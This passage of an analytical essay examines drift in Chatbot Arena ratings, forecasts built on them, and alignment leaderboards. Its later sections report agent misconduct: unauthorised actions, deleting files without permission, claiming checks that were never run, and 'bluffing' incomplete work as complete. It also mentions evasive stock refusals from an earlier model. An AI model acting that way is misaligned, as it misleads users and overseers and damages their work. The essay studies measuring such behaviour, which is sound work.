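Suppose two answers deserve 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale. A voter whose threshold for an acceptable answer is 4 picks the second, while a voter whose threshold is 7 rejects both, even though they also think the second is better.

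The overall share of rejections can't reveal a rising threshold, because better models kept arriving. A typical model in Arena's battles of August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of all battles in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Chen and colleagues therefore compared votes on the same two models over time:

P("both are bad") = pair effect + β × months since May 2023

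The pair effect accounts for how good the two models are, so β measures only how verdicts on unchanged pairs shifted. Because both models are frozen, any shift must come from the voters, the prompts or the platform, including how it runs the models.

The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), from an average of 17.1%. By August 2024 it was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023. Few pairs lasted that long, and the typical vote was on a pair that voters had judged over only 2.1 months. The 17.8-point rise therefore comes from many short, overlapping records, much like Elo's chain of chess careers.

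Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, so the two periods can be compared directly, without a regression. The share of rejections rose in all fourteen pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. These pairs include the June 2023 version of GPT-4 against Claude 2.0, two of the strongest models of their time, as well as pairs of small open models.

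### Prompts, serving and interface

Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate in 28 ways to test other explanations. It stayed between 0.97 and 2.61 points a month. These are some of the results, along with their separate estimates for individual voters:

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Adjusted for prompt language, content and difficulty | 1.63 | 0.15 |
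| Easy English prompts without follow-ups | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots only | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Models with published weights only | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Models with stable answer length only | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within periods between 11 major interface changes | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Within periods between all 56 interface changes | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Same network address over time | 1.90 | 0.13 |
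| Same address judging the same pair | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| First vote from each address, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

Harder prompts are the obvious alternative explanation for the trend. LMSYS had one AI model label the difficulty of every prompt afterwards by the same criteria, so these labels avoid the break that a new labeller caused in 2025. Adjusting for them barely changed the trend. But the labels are crude, and together with the other prompt features they explain only 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the unrecorded features were as closely related to the trend as the recorded ones, a complete description of the prompts would have to explain about 23% of the variation to remove the trend entirely. A log with the text of the prompts would allow a better test. The nearest substitute, prompts that recurred often, gave a rise of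 1.61 points, but with a standard error of 0.96.

A frozen model can also behave differently if the company running it changes its instructions or limits the length of its answers. Such changes may have been common, since only eight of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked had a stable answer length. One GPT-4 snapshot's answers became 4% shorter each month, while Llama 3 70B's became 5.9% longer. The rise is smaller but still clear among models with stable answer length, so changes in how models were served may explain part of it, though these pairs also cover different periods.

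The interface seems to matter less. The share of rejections changed by an average of 1.6 points, in either direction, when the battle page changed substantially, and by as much on dates without a major change. A larger jump came on 7 August 2024, when daily battles rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 and the share of rejections for the same pairs rose by 8.7 points. A sudden influx of different voters would fit this better than a gradual change in standards. Without that final week, the trend in rejections is 1.56 points a month.

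### Regular voters and newcomers

Verdicts also became harsher among votes from the same address, which suggests that the trend is not solely due to a changing crowd, such as early enthusiasts giving way to sceptics. The strictest test compares votes cast more than a month apart from the same address on the same pair, and it found a rise of 2.30 points a month. It uses only 11,642 votes, and several people in a household or office may share an address, but the result agrees with the broader one.

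Newcomers also became stricter over time. The chance that a new address's first vote would reject both answers from a given pair of models rose by 1.25 percentage points per month. These voters had no earlier recorded battles that could have raised their standards, so they probably brought higher expectations from using chatbots elsewhere. Voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote, which suggests that standards adjust slowly over many experiences.

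The evidence is weaker on why standards rose. The average strength of the models on Arena increased almost in a straight line, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months. For example, people may have begun to use chatbots for more important work. Voters may also have kept the same threshold but noticed more mistakes. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

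All of this evidence stops in August 2024, and rejection rates can't keep rising at the same pace indefinitely. At 1.71 percentage points a month, a pair with a 20% rejection rate in August 2024 would reach about 68% by December 2026. Arena's voters also choose to visit a site for comparing chatbots, so the general public's standards may have changed faster or slower than theirs.

### How steady the choices were

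Most of the additional rejections replaced decisive votes, whose share fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed. Among pairs at least 20 rating points apart, the stronger model won two thirds of the decisive votes. This fraction showed no trend from January to August 2024 (0.00 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). Estimating the ratings from alternate weeks and testing them on the other weeks gave a trend of 0.01, so the result does not depend on using the same votes to decide which model was stronger and to measure how often it won.

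Over those 7.4 months, the margin of error allows a change of 1.9 percentage points in either direction. A two-thirds share of decisive votes corresponds to a lead of 120 rating points, and raising or lowering that share by 1.9 percentage points changes the lead to 136 or 106. The data therefore exclude a collapse in voters' ability to tell models apart, but a change of about a tenth in the size of the rating gaps could go undetected. Opposite changes in individual pairs could also cancel out in the overall share.

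The record for 2023 is less reassuring, because the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level. From December onwards it stayed 4.1 to 6.0 percentage points below that level. A fall in this share from 71.7% to 66.7% would reduce a lead from about 160 rating points to 120, so the same difference between models would have produced a lead a quarter smaller.

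Chen and colleagues point out that the early figures come from few votes on a small set of models. The flat trend over the whole period doesn't show whether voters' choices were steady early on, because 92% of the votes on frozen pairs date from 2024 and dominate the estimate. Choices were steady in 2024, but a comparison that reaches back to the spring of 2023 includes months when they may not have been.

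Voters as a group can keep a steady standard even if individuals are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare the same pairs of saved answers. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, this would happen if everyone had a settled preference and expressed it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Such inconsistency narrows the rating gaps, as random clicking does, but it causes drift only if its amount changes.

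### Correcting verdicts with frozen models

Chen and colleagues used 18 frozen models to test their proposed correction for absolute verdicts. Each model had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted this shift from the verdicts on the model's own pairs and measured the remaining trend.

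Before the correction, the models' rejection rates rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of the 18 models. The correction reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month. Three models' rates still rose significantly and one model's fell significantly, so a change of a few points a year in a single model's rejection rate would still be hard to interpret.

The correction works because the shift was largely the same for all models. It would also remove a uniform shift caused by harder prompts or a new page layout, so its success doesn't prove that voters caused this one. This helps operators, who can apply the correction without knowing the cause.

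A single reference would be much less reliable, as an experiment in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) illustrates. In the first round, 63 researchers at Duke University rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea. In the second, typically about three weeks later, they rated the same human-written idea again, along with six AI ideas chosen by a system tuned to their first ratings. The tuning seemed to improve the AI ideas, but the gain disappeared when the analysis corrected for the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea.

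That rating had risen by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. If the researchers' standards moved, they became more lenient, the opposite of the trend on Arena. But an individual's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from ordinary inconsistency. The correction subtracted a very noisy number, so the lost gain is weak evidence that standards had shifted. Zhang and colleagues also found that the relative importance of originality, clarity and other criteria stayed stable.

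Absolute judgments can shift without any lasting change of standard. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of a rhetorical contrast in research papers annoyed them. One annotator's annoyance rate for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in a second batch, done on other days. Within each batch, the rate was flat. Because the items came in random order, the jump affected all groups of papers alike, so it distorted comparisons between groups less than it distorted the rates themselves.

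*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which one person rated the same chatbot answer 87 one time and 54 another. The study attributed only one of the inconsistencies it examined (2%) to instability in a genuine preference. Averaging over many voters and references cancels most of this noise, but it remains when a single item is repeated.

### How rejections narrow the rating gaps

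If a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model, more of these votes bring ratings closer together, as more ties do. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, hosts a copy of LMSYS's older ranking code, which treats these votes exactly like ties. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces code from Arena's own notebook that also combines the two kinds of vote.

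The Arena-Rank package later replaced this code and now calculates all of Arena's leaderboards. The improvements LMArena listed at its release, such as reweighting and faster calculation, don't concern ties. So the half-win rule probably still applies, though the announcement doesn't confirm it.

Chen and colleagues don't calculate what this rule does to ratings, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Suppose 64% of the votes on a pair are decisive, the stronger model wins two thirds of these, and the remaining 36% count as half a win. Its score is then

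0.64 × 2/3 + 0.36 × 1/2 = 60.7%

which corresponds to a lead of about 75 points. Now suppose that 14 points of decisive votes turn into "both are bad", roughly the rise between January and August 2024, and that the rest still split two to one:

0.50 × 2/3 + 0.50 × 1/2 = 58.3%

The lead falls to about 58 points. More than a fifth of the gap has disappeared, although neither the models nor the voters' preferences between them have changed. The effect depends on how the leaderboard counts the votes. With ordinary ties at 19% throughout, the alternatives are:

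| Counting rule | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| Ties and "both are bad" count as half a win | 75 | 58 |
| Ties count as half a win, "both are bad" excluded | 91 | 86 |
| Decisive votes only | 120 | 120 |

Another scoring rule makes the shift look like a decline in quality. *Arena 140K*, Stanford AIMS Lab's database version of the votes LMArena released in July 2025, records a tie as 0.5 but "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Under this rule, the stronger model's average result in the example would fall from 52% to 43%.

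On Arena itself, the compression applies mainly to old models that stay in the battles. Voters rejected any given pair more often over time, but better models kept replacing weaker ones, so the share of rejections across all battles ended almost where it had started. A comparison of two leading models in August 2024 didn't necessarily involve more rejections than one in May 2023. A chain of rating gaps between models from the same period, such as the one that connects the top scores of different years, may therefore have shrunk very little.

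This complicates the use of frozen models to correct the size of rating gaps. If an operator saw the lead in an old pair fall from 75 to 58 points and multiplied all current gaps by 75/58, the gaps between new models would become 29% wider. This correction would be wrong if voters rejected the new models' answers no more often than they used to reject the old models' answers. The operator should first check whether the gap between the old models also shrank in decisive votes.

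Fitting ratings only to decisive votes would remove the direct effect of rejections. Tang and colleagues found that leaving draws out of the updates improved predictions, while omitting the same number of votes at random did not, which gives this approach some support. But the mix of decisive votes can also change. Suppose the 14% of all votes that became rejections came from hard prompts, on which the stronger model used to win 80% of the time. It would then win only 63% of the remaining decisive votes, and its rating lead based on those votes would fall from 120 points to about 92.

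Voters' choices stayed steady in 2024, which suggests that the lost votes had split much like the rest, but this could change. Chen and colleagues suggest asking every voter separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, so that the site would still record a preference when neither is acceptable.

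## What forecasts based on ratings can support

A forecast that uses ratings can fail because AI develops differently than expected or because the scale changes before the deadline. How much the scale matters depends on the question. A forecast of which model will lead on a given day depends only on the ranking that day. A forecast of next year's top score also depends on the zero point and the size of the gaps staying the same until then. A claim that progress has sped up requires equal gaps to represent equal differences in strength in every year, but it doesn't require a fixed zero point.

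### Bets on the leader and on the top score

Traders on the betting market Polymarket can bet on which company will lead Arena's text leaderboard on 31 December 2026. According to the rules reproduced by Polymarket Explorer, the winner is the company whose model ranks highest with style control off. If models tie on rank, the higher unrounded score wins, and alphabetical order settles any remaining tie. A similar question for December 2025, listed in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, used the highest score with style control on.

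Drift that affects all models alike can't change the outcome of such bets. Raising every score by 50 points or halving every gap would leave the same company first. The choice of list can change the outcome, because style control reorders the models. Very small differences can also decide a bet, since Arena now gives every model its own rank even if confidence intervals overlap. On 22 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder were second and third with 1508.7 points each, according to a copy of the list that still names LMSYS as the operator. If they had been first and second, a difference of less than a tenth of a point would have decided the bet.

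Another Polymarket question depends on the scale itself, because it asks whether any model will reach a given score by the end of 2026, again with style control off (Polymarket Explorer, *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*). In late July, prices implied a 64% chance of reaching 1520, 20% for 1550 and 11% for 1600 (Orrery, *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score*). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1527.5 on the list of 28 October, but that list had style control on, so its score doesn't settle the question.

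Anyone betting on a threshold is also betting that Arena won't change its rules in a way that moves the top score. Even without a major change, published scores move a little. Claude Fable 5 had 1506 points on Arena's overview page in the second half of 2026 and 1503 on the list of 22 October. Gemini 3.8 Flash had 1493 and 1496, and Muse Spark 1.2 had 1500 and 1491. Movements of this size matter for a threshold a few points away, but not for one 100 points away.

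### A rule of 159 points a year

Longer forecasts usually extend a trend. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, found that the Arena scores of leading models rose almost in a straight line with their release dates. Readers have since used this version of the line:

score = 159.42 × year − 321,514.88

The year includes a fraction, so GPT-5's release in early August 2025 is 2025.6. By the Elo formula, a lead of 159 points means an expected score of about 71%, so a leading model should beat one released a year earlier in about 71% of their battles, ignoring ties. (The slope's rounding to two decimals alone can move a prediction by up to 10 points, because the formula multiplies it by more than 2,000.)

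The rule gives 1406 for GPT-5. Arena rated the chat version at 1430 and the version with high reasoning effort at 1442. Other leading models of mid-2025 were also above the line, which could have suggested that progress was speeding up. The results from 2026 point the other way:

| Model | Date | Rule | Arena score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 1406 | 1442 | +36 |
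| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1485 | 1503 | +18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 1589 | 1517 | −72 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 1601 | 1528 | −73 |

A likely reason for the shortfall is that the rule describes the wrong group of models. Pimpale and colleagues tested their methods on data from a leaderboard for models with published weights. Nine of those models had the highest score to date when they were released, from Vicuna-7B at 1005 to Qwen2.5-72B at 1259. A straight line fitted to those nine scores rises by 159.6 points a year, almost exactly the rule's slope.

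Open models were catching up with proprietary ones at the time. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best proprietary model led the best open one by 174 points in May 2023 and by only 7 in August 2024. The rule therefore extrapolates from a period of catching up that could not last long, since open models had almost drawn level. It has also stopped working for open models, giving 1488 for GLM-5, the best of them in March 2026, which scored 1454.

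The proprietary leaders improved more slowly. Pimpale and colleagues also list Arena scores for 14 of the models they tested as agents, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A line through the seven that set a new high, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, rises by about 77 points a year, which gives an expected score of 61% against a model a year older. Stanford HAI's figures suggest a similar pace of about 64 points a year, as the top score rose from 1322 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 1503 for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

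Arena's own chart of progress rises from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500, but much of the early rise came from Arena adding stronger models that already existed. The chart starts with Arena's first list, which Vicuna-13B led because GPT-4 wasn't on it yet.

Testing the slower line on later models requires converting between scales. Pimpale and colleagues list o1 at 1335, but Stanford HAI, using the history with style control, lists the same version at 1405. If every score is 70 points higher on the later scale, the line predicts 1440 for GPT-5 and 1533 for late October 2026, very close to the actual 1442 and 1528. But we can't tell from one model whether the scale was only shifted or also stretched. If Mixtral, the anchor, scored 1114 on both scales, the gap between it and o1 grew from 221 points to 291. Stretching the whole line by the same ratio gives 1451 for GPT-5 and 1574 for late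 October 2026, and 1574 is well above the actual 1528.

### How drift would bend the line

A forecasting rule fitted to the right models could still fail if the meaning of the scores changed. If scale compression shrank all new gaps by a fifth, a steady improvement of 80 points a year would appear as 64, and progress would seem to have slowed.

A change in the mix of prompts can have the opposite effect. Suppose each year's best model leads the previous year's by 200 points on coding prompts and 120 on all others. If coding's share of prompts rises from 30% to 60%, the overall lead rises from about 142 points to about 166, even though progress on each kind of prompt is unchanged. Arena began counting direct-chat battles in May 2026, and because these include more coding, they may have steepened the line in this way.

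Tuning a model to voters' taste, as Meta did with its Llama 4 entry, can also raise its score. If developers make answers more appealing in a single step, the trend line jumps and then continues at its old slope, but if they get better at it every year, the slope becomes steeper. A persuasive but wrong answer would affect the ratings the same way as a good one if voters didn't notice the error.

All three changes could occur together and partly cancel, so a straight line is not evidence that the scale has been stable. The line also doesn't explain why a model scores above or below it. The high scores of mid-2025 could have come from models that reason at length before answering, from answers that pleased voters more, or from the switch to style control. One could separate these explanations by collecting new votes that compare frozen models from several years on a fixed mix of prompts.

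### Using ratings to predict other results

Pimpale and colleagues used Arena scores mainly as a step towards predicting how well AI agents would do on tests of practical work. Their method has two steps, where σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

rating = c × date + d

success rate = σ(a × rating + b)

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

success rate = σ(ac × date + ad + b)

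The combined formula no longer contains the rating. If Arena doubled every score and added 300, new fits would halve a and adjust the other constants, and the forecast would be the same. This use of ratings therefore doesn't require a fixed zero point or unit, as long as all the scores come from the same list. The list must still place old and new models correctly relative to one another. Pimpale and colleagues warn that ratings have meaning only within the pool that produced them, and that a forecast expressed in Elo describes a future model's strength relative to the models of early 2025.

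The method was tested on 38 models by repeatedly fitting it to older models and predicting newer ones. For leading models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predictions from the release date alone. A summary score calculated from other benchmarks did slightly better than Arena ratings, with an error of 8.2 points. Some of the test periods covered only two months, so the results provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

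The real forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems from real projects. It predicted that in January 2026 a simple agent would solve 54% of them and the best agent 87%. Stanford HAI reports 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and about 76% for GPT-5.1, released in November. Both results fall between the two predictions and about ten points below the higher one, which is roughly the error seen in the tests. A few more months of progress would have narrowed the gap. The forecast was useful, but it doesn't confirm that Arena's scale was stable, because the method was designed not to depend on the scale's units.

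### Percentages and the converging frontier

Forecasters also use ratings to argue that the leading developers are converging. Rating gaps are often expressed as percentages, which have no fixed meaning on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The difference between ratings of 1500 and 1425 is 5% of the higher rating. Adding 1000 points to both reduces it to 3%, but the stronger model's expected score against the weaker one remains 61%.

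Stanford HAI gives most gaps in both forms. The expected scores in the last column below follow from the points:

| Comparison | Gap in points | Gap as a percentage | Expected score of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best proprietary and open models, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Best proprietary and open models, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| Best proprietary and open models, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
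| Best US and Chinese models, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| Best US and Chinese models, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

The percentages make even large leads look small. With a gap of 15.2%, the better model wins almost three battles in four. The same point gap also becomes a smaller percentage as scores rise, so the 174-point gap of 2023 would be only 12% of GLM-5's score in 2026. The report's summary gives the 49-point gap as 3.3% instead of 3.4%, apparently because it divides by the higher score.

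Similar gaps also lead to different conclusions. Stanford HAI describes the 49-point gap between proprietary and open models as having reopened, but the 39-point gap between the United States and China as effectively closed. These leads differ by about one percentage point in expected score. The gap between the two countries had also grown from 5 points to 39 in the preceding year, which is easy to miss when both figures are given as low single-digit percentages.

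The claim of convergence is better supported when the gaps are measured in points. In 2023, OpenAI's best model led Google's by 205 points, an expected score of 76%. By March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, so the first should score about 53% against the fourth. Last year's edition of the report put the top four's range at about 97 points, though possibly on a version of the score without style control. Arena's voters have found it harder to choose between the leading companies' models.

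Whether the models' abilities have converged is less certain. Two models can differ greatly on difficult work and still be almost equal on everyday prompts that both handle well. Expert-level prompts separate models more sharply, but they made up only 5.5% of all prompts when Arena introduced the category. The size of the gap also depends on which companies are included. Meta's best model at the time had 1335 points, so the eight developers that Stanford HAI plots covered a range of 168 points.

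### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster who wants to avoid the effects of changing voters can use the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines benchmarks with answer keys or other fixed scoring rules. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying method. No single test covers all models, because old ones fail the hard tests and new ones get nearly everything right on the easy ones. The method links the tests through models that took several of them, by fitting

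score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

This formula closely resembles the Bradley–Terry model, with benchmarks as opponents. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

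As on Arena, the data don't determine the zero point or the unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 has 150, so percentage differences between index values are as meaningless as those between Arena scores.

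The index avoids several kinds of drift. A benchmark's questions don't change when its users' interests do, and its answer key doesn't become stricter. Anyone who has stored an old model can run it on a new benchmark, which adds a direct link between periods. An appealing style doesn't raise a model's score on a question with one correct answer.

Developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks, as they can to Arena, and test questions can end up in training data. Many of the scores come from outside sources that ran the models with different tools and instructions, so part of an apparent improvement may come from better test conditions. Errors in a benchmark limit how high a model can score. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet.

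Capability scores depend on the choice of benchmarks, just as Arena ratings depend on the pool of models. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, much as near-identical models can shift a Bradley–Terry fit. A single score also obscures specialisation. Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places in images, so adding more coding tests would raise Claude models' scores relative to those of Google's models.

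Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year, when reasoning models spread. They also found that the rate nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, in simulations without any acceleration, their method produced at least a doubling 38% of the time on average. The increase in the real data was slightly less than a doubling, a factor of 1.95, so it is weak evidence of acceleration on its own. A separate measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete, also suggested faster progress from 2024.

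The index and Arena agree reasonably well on how the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 divides between the periods before and after o1. On the index's original scale, 35% of the gain came after o1 (0.37 of 1.05 units). On Arena with style control, the share is 31%, based on scores of 1322 for GPT-4, 1405 for o1 and 1442 for GPT-5. The comparison has only three models, and their Arena scores come from different lists, but a large distortion affecting just one of the two periods would probably have pushed the shares further apart.

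## What ratings can show about progress in alignment

A model is aligned to the extent that it acts as its users and developers intend, which includes not deceiving them and not doing things they haven't authorised. Some leaderboards score models on this behaviour relative to one another. A rise in such a score means that a model behaved better relative to its competitors, but it doesn't show how often the model still misbehaves.

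### What halving misconduct does to a rating

Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10% of tasks and its successor in 5%. Both attempt the same tasks, and a model wins if it behaves properly and the other doesn't. All other pairs are ties. If the two models' failures are independent of each other, then

new model wins: 10% × 95% = 9.5% of tasks

new model loses: 5% × 90% = 4.5% of tasks

The remaining 86% are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the new model scores 52.5%, a lead of 17 points. If the leaderboard uses only decisive pairs, the new model wins 68% of them, a lead of 130 points. The same calculation for rarer misconduct gives:

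| Misconduct rate, old to new | Lead with ties as half a win | Lead on decisive pairs alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 17 points | 130 points |
| 1% to 0.5% | 1.7 points | 121 points |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 0.2 points | 120 points |

If ties count as half a win, the safer model's lead is about 3.5 points for each percentage point the misconduct rate falls, so halving a rate that is already low barely changes the rating. If ties are excluded, each halving adds about the same number of points, whether it prevents 50 incidents per 1,000 tasks or 0.5 per 1,000.

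Neither scale gives the misconduct rate itself. A company that will release an agent only if it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks can't check this from a rating. It would have to measure the actual rate of at least one model, such as the anchor. On decisive pairs, it could then convert the other ratings:

odds of misconduct = anchor's odds of misconduct / 10^(lead over the anchor / 400)

A model rated 200 points above the anchor misbehaves in about 1.3% of tasks if the anchor misbehaves in 4%, but in only 0.13% if the anchor misbehaves in 0.4%.

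This conversion fails if the same tasks tend to make both models misbehave. Suppose the models with rates of 10% and 5% both misbehave on the same 4% of tasks. The new model then wins 6% of pairs and loses 1%, so its lead based on decisive pairs alone is 311 points instead of 130. If ties count as half a win, its lead stays at 17 points, because that lead depends only on the difference between the two rates.

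Rare misconduct also leaves few decisive pairs. If two models misbehave at rates of 1% and 0.5%, only about 15 of every 1,000 pairs are decisive, and measuring the rating lead with a standard error of 20 points would take about 23,000 pairs.

On a general leaderboard, people vote mostly on qualities other than alignment, and they may not notice misconduct. Arena found a behaviour it calls "bluffing" in its users' agent sessions, in which an agent presents incomplete work as complete. Users who believe the work is complete will probably be pleased with the agent, so bluffing can raise a score based on preferences or praise.

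### Scores that depend on the raters' standard

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) contains an early case of a changed standard. Anthropic trained models to be harmless using feedback from an AI model that followed written principles. Crowdworkers compared the models' answers in pairs, which produced separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. An earlier Anthropic model, trained to be both helpful and harmless, had often avoided sensitive questions with stock refusals. For the new comparisons, Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer a harmless answer that engaged with the question over an evasive one.

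The harmlessness scores of the company's older types of model then looked much closer together than they had in the earlier work. Bai and colleagues suspected that the new instructions had lowered the score of the often evasive model and raised that of a model trained only to be helpful. For example, if an evasive model wins 80 of 100 comparisons, it leads by 241 points. If 40 of those wins came from stock refusals and the new instructions turn half of those 40 into losses, the model wins 60 comparisons and leads by 70 points. A reader who compared the two sets of scores without knowing about the instructions might conclude that one model had become less harmless or the other more harmless.

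Absolute scores also depend on the raters' standards. Bai and colleagues also used a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, and cautioned that different crowdworkers might apply it differently. Arena's voters became more likely to reject answers from unchanged models, so an absolute score from human raters can fall even if the model's behaviour doesn't change.

Models can also act as the raters. Chang, Piff and colleagues, in *EigenBench*, have models judge one another on a value such as kindness, and give more weight to judges that themselves score well:

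model's score = sum over all judges of (judge's score × share of its approval that goes to the model)

Suppose model A gives 60% of its approval to its own answers and 40% to B's, while B gives 30% to A's and 70% to its own. The only scores that satisfy the formula and add up to 100% are 43% for A and 57% for B. If both models become kinder to the same degree, the judges may divide their approval as before, and neither score changes. A new model also becomes a judge, so adding it can change the standard as well as the competition. These scores can rank the models in one pool, but changes in score from one year's pool to the next are hard to interpret.

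### Arena's Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions in which a model carries out a user's task with tools such as a command line and web search. The index covers failures including unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and Arena said that alignment was improving across generations. It added that even the leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran. Arena announced the index together with a $200 million funding round, so it had a commercial interest in how the index was received.

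The statement about generations compares older and newer models within one index, so the same definitions apply to all of them. This makes it much safer than comparing scores from different years. Agent Arena's leaderboard had opened only four months earlier, so the sessions probably also come from a fairly short period. But the comparison doesn't show how far behaviour has improved since 2023, or whether the remaining misconduct is rare enough for a particular use.

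The 90,000 sessions average about 3,300 per model. With that many sessions for each version, a fall in a model's misconduct rate from 1% to 0.5% would probably be detectable, because the difference would be more than twice its standard error. A fall from 0.2% to 0.1% would be hard to distinguish from chance, because the difference would be about the same size as its standard error.

Arena lists the index among its Agent Arena rankings, which score working sessions instead of pairwise votes. In the original method, Agent Arena draws a model at random for each session. A model's score on each signal, such as whether the user marks the task as a success, is then

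net improvement = average outcome with this model − average outcome with a baseline mix of models

Arena typically gives every model an equal share of the baseline. Random assignment is a major strength because old and new models receive similar tasks on any given day. If users chose the models themselves, they might give the hardest work to the newest model.

The baseline makes scores relative to the current pool of models, as fixing the pool's average does for ratings. Adding a strong model therefore lowers the scores of unchanged models, and an improvement shared by every model doesn't change them.

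Agent Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so that its scores reflect what agents are doing now. Suppose an unchanged model misbehaves in 2% of short tasks and 6% of long ones. If long tasks grow from a quarter of sessions to half, its overall rate rises from 3% to 4%, and recency weighting makes the score follow this change faster. But if every model's rate rises by one percentage point, subtracting the baseline removes the increase, so the relative scores stay the same even though users encounter a third more misconduct.

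Recency weighting helps less with retired models. A retired model has only old sessions, and reducing all their weights by the same factor doesn't change their average. If tasks have become harder since it left the leaderboard, the method compares its results on easier tasks with other models' results on harder ones. The retired model then looks too good, and progress since then looks too small.

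If the Alignment Index uses the same calculation, these effects apply to its scores too. Models active over the same months could still be compared, but an index value from October 2026 could not be compared with one from October 2027 without further information. In November, Arena tied Agent Arena's scores to a set of established models. This removes the effect of newcomers only if those models and Arena's access to them don't change. These models also need new sessions as the tasks change, just as frozen models on the text leaderboard need new votes.

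On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,487 on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), one of the Agent Arena rankings, 107 points ahead of the next model. On an Elo scale, that lead would mean an expected score of 65%. But the Coding Index combines signals from sessions instead of votes, so readers can't assume that its points mean the same thing.

### Redefined signals and recalculated scores

In autumn 2026, Arena changed what two of Agent Arena's signals measure. One of them, steerability, had been the share of a user's corrections that a model carried out. Arena says this gave models that made more mistakes more chances to pass, and gave no credit for getting things right the first time. Since 30 September, the signal has counted every turn that Arena can judge, with a larger penalty for mistakes that users have to correct repeatedly.

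Changing how a score is defined can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 16 of them when asked, while model B makes 4 and fixes 2. If the old score is the share of mistakes fixed, A scores 80% and B scores 50%. If the new score is the share of turns without a mistake, A scores 80% and B scores 96%. No formula can convert the old score into the new one, because the old score doesn't include the number of mistakes.

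On 12 October, Arena stopped measuring how many turns a model needs to recover from a command-line error and began measuring errors per command. An AI judge now decides what counts as an error, because the previous rules had flagged correct tests and empty searches and missed some real failures. Arena reported that many models had shifted.

For both signals, Arena promised to publish backfilled scores, which apply the new definition to old sessions. Without these scores, a reader who compares October with September may mistake the effect of a new definition for better behaviour. Backfilling is possible because the sessions are on record, much as chess engines can grade games from the 1970s. Arena could also backfill the Alignment Index if it later revised its definition of, say, deceptive completion, but it would need to run the same judge on old and new sessions.

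### Fixed scenarios

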